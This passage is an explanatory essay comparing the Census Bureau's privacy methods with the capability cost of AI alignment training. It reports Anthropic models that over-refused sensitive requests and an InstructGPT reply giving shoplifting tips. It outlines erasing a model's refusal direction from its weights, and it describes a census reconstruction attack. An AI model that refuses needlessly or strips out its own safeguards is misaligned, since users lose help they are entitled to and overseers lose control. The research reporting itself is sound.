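For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging the records of households that stood out from their neighbours with those of similar households nearby. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) gives the example of the only Asian American household in a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. The Bureau could swap that household's record with that of an otherwise identical household of another race in the next block. Each block kept its correct number of people, but some of their characteristics were wrong. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, so outsiders could not calculate the error.

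Swapping still left much information in the tables. Suppose one table shows that a block's three residents are two women in their thirties and a man of 72, and another shows that the only Asian resident is male. The Asian resident must be the man of 72. Anyone with a commercial database that lists his name, address, age and sex can then learn the race he reported to the census. A computer can do this for the whole country by searching for a set of individual records that fits all the published totals.

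The Bureau tried this attack on its own 2010 data. John Abowd, its chief scientist at the time, gave the results in a 2021 court declaration. His team used about 6.2 billion published statistics to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 309 million people. The reconstructed record exactly matched a real one for 46% of the population, or 71% if the age could be off by a year. The team then linked the records to commercial databases and correctly identified 52 million people, 17% of the population. An attacker with names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own could have identified up to 179 million.

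Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. An inhabited block has about 50 residents on average, so an age and sex chosen at random will often match somebody who lives there. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, they simulated such random guesses and found a match 53% of the time. When they also gave each invented record the block's most common race and ethnicity, 41% of the records matched a resident on every characteristic. This is close to the Bureau's 46%, so most of its matches could have been due to chance.

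Abowd and colleagues answered much of this objection in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. These blocks contained 3.4 million identifiable people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer would always be wrong for these people, but the attack was right for 95% of them. That is about 1% of the population, far below the 52 million in the original result, but Title 13 has no exception for disclosures that affect few people.

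Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau could have stopped the attack by publishing much less detail. According to Desfontaines, it chose DP because DP kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. Abowd and colleagues report that heavier swapping with similar accuracy did not stop the attack, and that withholding enough figures to stop it would have ruined the data for redistricting. Overhead therefore favoured DP, because the law ruled out doing nothing and the alternatives that worked would have made the data less useful.

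### How the 2020 system works

The Bureau's system, the TopDown Algorithm, adds random noise to counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. A few figures get no noise, including the population of each state, which determines its seats in Congress, and the number of housing units in each block.

Adding noise makes some counts negative, and the county counts no longer add up to their state's total. The algorithm therefore sets the national figures first, then adjusts the state counts to fit them, and continues down to the blocks. At each level it searches for non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly and are as close as possible to the noisy counts.

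These corrections also cause errors. Suppose a block group has ten blocks, and all 30 of its Hispanic residents live in one of them. The noise adds 3, 2 and 1 to three of the other blocks, subtracts 3, 2 and 1 from another three, and leaves the rest unchanged. The algorithm can't publish negative counts, so it raises the three negative ones to zero, which brings the total to 36. To get back to 30 with the smallest overall change, it lowers the count in every block that has a positive one. The block where all the Hispanic residents live ends up with about 28, and the other two residents are counted in blocks that have none. The noise averages out to zero, but the corrections tend to shift counts from places where a group is concentrated to places where it is absent.

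For the redistricting data, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing. About 35% of the budget for people went to the state level and 31% to block groups, but only 4% went to individual blocks. Counts for single blocks are therefore noisy, and the Bureau advised users to combine blocks so that the errors would partly cancel out.

### How complaints raised the budget

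The Bureau had planned a much smaller budget. It ran successive versions of the system on the 2010 census so that users could judge them before 2021 by comparing the results with the figures already published.

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Test data, 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Test data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
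| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The first version alarmed many users. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) used it to recalculate US death rates, which depend on population counts, and found that the rates changed most for Black and Hispanic people and for thinly populated areas. The Bureau improved the algorithm in response to such complaints, and it also raised ε. When it announced the final setting, it gave a target for accuracy: in any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

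The total ε more than quadrupled between the 2020 test data and the final version. An ε of 17 by itself guarantees almost no privacy, but the exact calculation for this kind of noise shows that an attacker who knew everyone else's record and had to choose between two versions of the last one would still be wrong about 13% of the time. This protection is weaker than the Bureau first intended, but much stronger than what the 2010 tables gave people in the blocks that Abowd's team reconstructed perfectly.

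Hart (2026) argues in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a policy decision. The table supports this argument. Nothing in the mathematics changed between April and June 2021 that could have justified raising ε by 7.41, but users had told the Bureau how much accuracy they needed.

### What the noise did to the data

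Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) made the best-known criticism of the system's accuracy in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. They used the April 2021 test data to simulate drawing voting districts. The system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, and the resulting biases were hard to predict. They concluded that districts drawn with the data would probably violate the equal-population rule as courts currently interpret it. They could still use the noisy data to predict people's race accurately from their names and addresses.

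In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied to the last point. They argued that predicting someone's race from their surname and neighbourhood relies on facts about groups, which differential privacy doesn't try to hide. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic about redistricting. They tested the algorithm on reconstructed data for Texas and found that it did not threaten mapmakers' ability to balance district populations or detect racially polarised voting. The final privacy budget was also considerably larger than in any version that Kenny and colleagues had simulated in detail.

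In 2024 a second study by Kenny and colleagues, *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, compared DP directly with swapping. The researchers found the raw noisy counts too inaccurate to use without special statistical methods, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. With those methods, the data were about as accurate as swapped data. The errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. Those other errors are large; the Bureau estimates that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents, for reasons unrelated to privacy protection.

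This is the most useful evidence on overhead in the census because it comes from a team that had criticised the new system and compares differential privacy with the previous method rather than with perfect data.

### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had published any of the new data. The state argued that the law required the Bureau to provide accurate counts for redistricting, and that the Bureau planned to provide deliberately wrong ones. It also blamed differential privacy for delays, which the Bureau attributed to the pandemic. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method, in part because the harm was still speculative. Alabama dropped the case that September. Mapmakers across the country later used the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report.

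In 2025 America First Legal, a law group co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought another case seeking new 2020 census results, even though the state populations that determine seats in Congress contained no noise. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The case has since reached the Supreme Court, but the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* describes it as a challenge to imputation (filling in missing answers) and no longer lists noise among the questions for the court. Opponents of DP therefore never got a ruling that it was unlawful or had made the data unusable.

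### The order of June 2026

They got what they wanted from the executive branch. On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, and states that noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product". The agencies must instead prefer coarsening (rounding figures, combining groups or publishing ranges) and may use suppression (leaving figures out) only as a last resort.

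The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* confirms that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau can't return to swapping, the method it used in 2010. Some randomness is still allowed. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) lists random subsampling and random rounding among the permitted methods, because these leave the underlying records intact.

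The order makes accuracy a primary objective but doesn't explain why noise is incompatible with it. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. At a statistics conference in August, the Bureau's leaders said that noise is difficult to explain to users and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. They offered anecdotes but no research, according to Jarosz and colleagues. Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also questioned whether there was enough technical evidence.

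The officials have a point that ranges are easier to explain than altered counts. Anyone can understand what is missing from a table that gives a town's population of over-80s as "10 to 19", but if the table gives 17 when the true number is 14, most readers will take 17 as a fact. This is a better argument against swapping than against DP, though, because the Bureau published the TopDown code and the amount of noise but kept the swapping rate secret.

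Critics reply that the order can't deliver both privacy and useful data. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) quotes five research organisations, which predicted there would "either be less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both". The same article cites a simulation by the Bureau, which found that without noise it could publish only 10% of the figures it now releases in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Association of Public Data Users adds in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

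A simple calculation supports the association. Rounding a count to the nearest 5 causes a typical error of 1.4, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 1. An attacker might know that 12 people in a village have an illness and want to find out whether one more person does. The village would publish 10 if that person is healthy (a true count of 12) and 15 if that person is ill (a true count of 13). The attacker would learn the answer with certainty from the rounded count, whereas the noise would have left real doubt. To prevent this, the village would have to round much more coarsely or publish nothing.

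Officials insist they will not accept weaker confidentiality. Acting director George Cook said the Bureau's interpretation of Title 13 has not changed and that it still can't publish anything that would allow someone to reconstruct individual records. If so, the Bureau will have to publish less detail, and it acknowledges that this is most likely for small areas and small groups.

### Effects so far

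The order first disrupted the release schedule of the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey that asks about income, housing, health insurance and dozens of other subjects. The Bureau usually publishes one-year figures in early September, but on August 4 it postponed them indefinitely while it looked for methods that complied with the order. It released them on October 29. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that any data had gone missing.

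The one-year figures are an easy test, however, because they cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables. The five-year figures cover every place. They normally come out in December, but the Census Bureau (2026) said on December 4 that it was working towards January 2027. They will show only part of the effect, since four of the five years of data have the old protections. The five-year figures for 2029 will be the first without any noise.

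Some datasets will keep their noise for now because contracts require it. The Bureau's statistics on jobs and employers use state unemployment insurance records, and about a dozen states require noise infusion in their data-sharing agreements. The Bureau will continue to add noise until it renegotiates those agreements. The states could insist on this because they own data the Bureau needs, but individual census respondents can't.

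The consequences for the 2030 census could be greater. The Bureau had planned it around DP and now has to start again, with test data due in mid-2027. Its officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures for only some areas. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find such data unusable.

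Accounts of the August conference differ on how much will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports that the Bureau will not discontinue any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on notes from other attendees, reports that the Bureau will withdraw entire datasets. Both could be partly right if a product continues with many of its tables missing. The Bureau has not published a full list of changes.

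The order has also become part of a political dispute over which questions the census should include. Jarosz and colleagues write that leaked plans for 2030 cited it as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity. In September the administration formally proposed to stop asking about race and to leave most non-citizens without green cards out of a key set of results, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Bureau officials deny that the ban on noise had political aims. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030, but much of the preparation would be over by then.

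### Visible errors and organised users

The 2020 data were about as accurate as the 2010 data, yet they met far more resistance. Desfontaines argues that the errors had become transparent and therefore impossible to ignore. Swapping kept the total for each block correct, and users could treat everything else as correct too. DP changed even the totals and made some blocks appear to contain children but no adults. In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy similarly argue that the change exposed an illusion of precision that both the Bureau and its users had relied on.

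The people who noticed the errors were also well placed to complain. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, has more than 800 member organisations, including builders, counties and medical associations. A wrong count can affect a school's budget or a researcher's results. DP slightly lowers the risk of identification for each of more than 300 million people, most of whom have never heard of it. Few people will lobby for this protection, because nobody can see its benefit. CTData's guide for Connecticut data users describes identifying individuals from published data as possible in theory, but not something that has happened yet.

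This imbalance explains the rise in ε better than it explains the ban, which the organised users did not ask for. In September 2026 the Census Project wrote to the Secretary of Commerce to complain about the ACS delay, which it blamed on the ban. APDU says that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. These users had wanted less noise, but they want detailed tables even more, and coarsening removes them. The pressure for a ban came from elsewhere. Talking Points Memo reports that right-wing groups, including some associated with Miller and with the head of the White House budget office, had long opposed the Bureau's privacy methods. Visible errors probably made the ban easier to justify, whereas nobody could have identified a wrong number produced by swapping.

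The other possible explanation is that the data were too inaccurate, and for some purposes they were. The 2019 test data would have distorted death rates in rural counties, and even the final figures are unreliable for a single block or a very small group. A town planner who needs to know how many toddlers live on a few streets has a legitimate complaint. The Bureau could have dealt with such complaints as it did in 2021, by raising ε again or giving more of the privacy budget to blocks. Instead, the order bans both swapping and DP and replaces them with methods that do the most damage to data about the same small places. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and APDU warns that even county-level figures may become difficult to publish there.

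The Bureau's scientists had considered detailed tables essential and accepted noise to keep them. The department's new leaders gave priority to publishing unaltered numbers, even if that meant losing detail. The law and the accuracy of the method did not change between 2021 and 2026.

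## Measuring how much capability alignment training costs

Alignment training is the part of post-training (training after a model's initial training on text) that teaches a language model to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. Users can seldom measure how it affects a model's abilities, because developers rarely release an otherwise identical model without it. Researchers' estimates of the effect range from a loss of more than 30 points on a 100-point scale to a gain.

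Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the difference between two scores on the same tests:

tax = score before alignment training − score after alignment training

Leike's unit would express this difference as extra computation, but published measurements usually report only the number of points. The definition also leaves out the filters that run alongside a deployed model and the separate overhead of keeping a model's reasoning readable.

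InstructGPT is a good example because OpenAI published scores from before and after alignment training. SQuAD 2.0 is a test with questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. It gives up to 100 points for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3 scored 69.75 when its prompt included a few solved examples. After alignment training it scored 51.95, so the tax was 17.8 points, about a quarter of the original score. OpenAI then changed the training recipe and the model scored 69.93, slightly better than GPT-3, for a tax of −0.18 points.

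### How RLHF works, and what it cost OpenAI

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered requests, and training reinforced the answers that the reward model scored highly.

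The last stage maximises the average of a formula with three terms:

reward(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + γ · log π(z)

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. π₀(y|x) is the same probability at the end of the imitation stage, so the β term penalises the model for drifting too far from how it behaved then. In the γ term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and the term is higher when the model still predicts that passage well.

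OpenAI first set γ to zero, which produced the 17.8-point drop. It then set γ to 27.8, which mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, and most of the drops shrank or disappeared. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training text mixed in |
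|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The fix worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, alignment training lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2. The fix also doubled the training time of this stage. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β instead, which takes less compute, but even at 100 times the usual value, a small model's scores did not fully recover and its reward fell significantly.

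The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and the imitation stage took 4.9. Together they come to 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's initial training. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole project is several times higher, so most of the expense was probably staff, data and experiments.

### Whether larger models pay less

A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had looked for an alignment tax from a much lighter intervention than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before every request. They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the conversations, apparently because they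 handled the extra text poorly, but the two largest did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), did use RLHF. Bai and colleagues collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained models of various sizes on both. The small models did worse after training on a wide range of tests, which they call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about equally well when it did. RLHF also made models that Anthropic had already specialised in code better at programming.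 Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

The paper mentions a possible confounder, which is that the training data may have suited the largest models better than the small ones. The rankings compared answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled what the largest models would write anyway.

InstructGPT doesn't fit the pattern. Without pretraining text mixed in, its largest version lost 17.8 points on SQuAD, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version lost 10.8. HellaSwag was the only general test both companies used. Anthropic's large models improved on it without any pretraining text mixed in, while OpenAI's got worse until OpenAI added some. Most of Anthropic's other tests were multiple choice, whereas SQuAD, DROP and translation require the model to write an answer in a particular style,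 which RLHF is more likely to disturb. Size seems to help, but the choice of test and the training method matter at least as much.

### Why developers adopted it anyway

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". RLHF was adopted, and *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage) and reinforcement learning as the mainstream ways of aligning models in industry.

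The main reason is that people liked the result. OpenAI's contractors preferred the large InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

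The tests that showed an alignment tax also had little to do with how customers used the product. About 57% of the requests in OpenAI's data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. A customer who wanted a product description would not have noticed the lower SQuAD score. Bai and colleagues conclude that there is "little reason to deploy" models without alignment training.

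RLHF is weak evidence that developers will accept overhead for the sake of safety, because its main benefit was a better product. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm when it trained InstructGPT. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model suggested targeting a quiet part of the store and switching bar codes.

Training a model to avoid harm conflicts with making it useful. Early in Anthropic's project, many of its models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues write that this "greatly limited these models' utility". They think the training had rewarded harmlessness too much, since a model can score well on harmlessness just by refusing. They partly solved the problem by raising the share of requests for help in the training data.

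### Reasoning models

Recent measurements focus on this harder part of alignment, teaching a model to refuse. Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They then trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with suitable replies, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every reply is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, taken from an earlier paper, the model reasons at length about the request before replying.

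They tested ability on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). For safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a classifier count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
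| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The tax was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but the model lost more capability than it had gained from reasoning training. Reasoning training had itself made the model much less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that the best reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other language models.

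Both versions of the safety training took very little computing power, 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs. The main drawback for a developer would be the model's reduced capability.

Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave different results. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, or two more wrong answers on the 198-question test, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so they resembled what this model already produced. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points and slightly increased its harmful answers.

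These results probably overstate how much capability a careful developer would lose. The training data contained only harmful requests, so nothing in it reinforced the model's mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a training stage that aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. The results are also noisy because the tests are small. AIME24 has 30 questions, so the 10-point drop with SafeChain is three questions.

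Other researchers have since proposed ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, using rewards that can be checked automatically.

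### Keeping safety training away from other abilities

Sun and colleagues try to remove one cause of the tax directly. The gradient that safety training follows may overlap with the gradient for general ability, so a step that teaches the model to refuse also changes parameters in a direction that matters for, say, answering factual questions. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, subtracts the overlap before each step:

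g_new = g_safe − Σ (g_safe · uⱼ) uⱼ

The vectors uⱼ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other, and span the directions that matter for general ability. In a model with only two parameters, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and general ability depends on the direction (1, 0), the overlap is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The model still learns to be safer, but more slowly, and to a first approximation its general ability stays the same.

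The approximation holds only for small steps, because the important directions shift as the model changes. Sun and colleagues therefore use a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers to recalculate them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the training method. The method protects only what those examples cover. With only helpfulness examples, the model still lost much of its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

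They tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety training examples. The training had an imitation stage followed by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table gives the unweighted average of six tests of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, and the score on StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

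| Training | Qwen, six general tests | Qwen, StrongReject | Llama, six general tests | Llama, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 56.9 | 44.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 51.8 | 95.5 | 43.1 | 99.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 54.1 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| With projection | 55.0 | 97.1 | 47.9 | 94.5 |

Projection reduced the capability loss from 5.1 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. Mixing in general data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, preserved about as much capability but lost a large part of the safety. It also took longer than projection. The imitation stage took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixing.

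The improvement was uneven. Most of Qwen's recovery came on a test of following precise instructions. Ordinary safety training had cut its score from 64 to 52, and projection brought it back to 64. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen scored 70.6 with projection and 72.1 with ordinary safety training. Projection also made Llama less safe on a second test, which uses requests from real conversations. Llama scored 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without it.

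Sun and colleagues' headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 34% to 43% for Qwen, is less informative because it averages the percentage change on each test, which lets tests with low starting scores dominate. About 7.5 of the 9 points of improvement come from SimpleQA, where the model answered 3% of questions correctly instead of 0.5%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests as well.

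### Alignment during initial training

A developer could also begin alignment earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems were tempted to misbehave but chose not to. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

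The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the other model 9%. On scenarios that none of the artificial documents covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. The advantage remained after both models received the same post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained models' rates were 34% and 9%.

The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of initial training, it fell to 47%, and most of the safety benefit remained. That version needs very little extra data or computation, and a developer can apply it to an existing model. Tice and colleagues describe the alignment tax as minimal, but some individual losses are substantial. Both late versions dropped from 53% to 47% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

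Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, which was too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The original web text was also selected partly because it produced good results on several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores. The experiment has a major advantage over most others because the researchers made both models themselves and know exactly how they differ.

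Tice and colleagues expect developers to be more likely to implement a safety technique with a low tax. They count both lost capability and difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, and note that their method needs no new algorithm. The prediction is reasonable, and Ouyang and colleagues made a similar one in 2022, but neither study tested it against developers' decisions.

### Who bears the loss

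An average can hide large differences between users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces capability for people who write in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 27 and 72 billion parameters. The developers had not released versions without safety training, so the researchers compared each model with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Such copies are possible because a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activations, which an engineer can erase from the weights while leaving most other abilities intact.

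They asked both versions questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. The cost for a language is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals won, and the extra cost is the difference from English:

extra cost for a language = cost for that language − cost for English

Only the second figure is easy to interpret. If the two versions were equally helpful and the judge had to choose one, the measured loss would be about 50% even though there was no real loss.

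Safety training reduced helpfulness more for speakers of most of the other languages than for English speakers, and in many cases it also protected them less. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness with most of the models. Qwen3-32B's safety training barely worked in some languages, which is the only reason it seemed to reduce helpfulness very little for speakers of those languages.

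False refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the two easier sets, the two versions refused about equally often, but the judge still preferred the version without safety training more often in other languages than in English, usually because its answers were more practical and thorough. A company would miss this loss if it counted only refusals, and would miss much of the rest if it tested only in English.

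### Why the figures disagree

An alignment tax is hard to judge without knowing how much safety improved. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by about 0.24 points for each percentage point by which it reduced harmful answers, while DirectRefusal lowered them by about 0.52. SafeChain's ratio is better, but it still left harmful answers in 31% of cases, so a developer who can't tolerate that rate may have no use for it.

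Researchers also use different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model that had no alignment training. Sun and colleagues started with models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so they measured the capability lost in a second round of safety training but not any lost in the first. Yoon and colleagues used copies without refusals, which keep everything else that alignment training taught the model. Erasing a direction to remove refusals may also damage unrelated abilities. If it does, the copy is less capable than the same model would be without alignment training, and the comparison understates the capability lost to safety training.

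Isolating the effect of alignment training requires comparing two models that differ in nothing else, and outside researchers can afford to do this only with small models. Tice and colleagues' models are far less capable than the leading ones, and Sun and colleagues' have 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the recent studies measured how much capability a leading closed model loses to alignment training. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that it would lose less than a small model. But its developer may train it to refuse a wider range of requests, which could increase the loss.

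The choice of tests can raise or lower the measured capability loss. Ordinary tests of mathematics or knowledge rarely contain anything that sounds dangerous, so they don't trigger false refusals. They also don't measure calibration, such as whether a model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A model that becomes overconfident in training keeps the same accuracy score but is less useful to a doctor who needs to know when to doubt it. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically makes a model's range of outputs much narrower, which is a reason to check calibration.

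Narrow benchmarks can also overstate the alignment tax. An aligned model may know the answer but phrase it in a way the test doesn't expect, and SQuAD deducts points for extra words. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of Lambada's questions changed scores much more than their alignment prompt did. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from question formatting.

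A badly tuned comparison also exaggerates the tax and makes a proposed remedy look better. The two versions of InstructGPT differ in one setting, γ, and the tax on SQuAD was 17.8 points with one value and zero with the other. If OpenAI had published only the first result, RLHF would have appeared to carry a very large tax. Sun and colleagues list optimizer settings among the possible causes of the tax and call for stronger comparisons that give every method equal computation. But in their own experiment, projection got about 60% more training time than the ordinary method.

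Studies of the same data can disagree. The paper that introduced SafeChain reported that training on the dataset improved reasoning on some tests, while Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance of safety and ability, but the short, fixed thoughts in DirectRefusal did the most damage. Short reasoning may do harm only when it is the same every time instead of suited to the question.

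### The missing decisions

The most direct evidence that the tax affects adoption would be a company's record showing that it rejected a training method that made its model safer because of the points the model lost on internal tests. None of these studies contains such a record. Huang and colleagues list several alternative methods that industry has not widely adopted, such as Circuit Breakers, but they don't say whether lost ability was the reason. Those methods may have had other drawbacks, or companies may have seen no need for them.

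Anthropic's overcautious models are the closest example. Bai and colleagues saw that the models had become less useful, so they changed the mixture of training data to make them more helpful. They kept RLHF but gave harmlessness less weight, much as the Census Bureau kept differential privacy but raised ε. They describe the loss of usefulness from the first mixture but don't quantify it.

Companies have the data to fill this gap, since they test many versions of a model before releasing one, but they have little reason to publish it. A company that announced it had rejected a safer method because the resulting model scored a few points lower would invite criticism and reveal to competitors what its training can and can't do.

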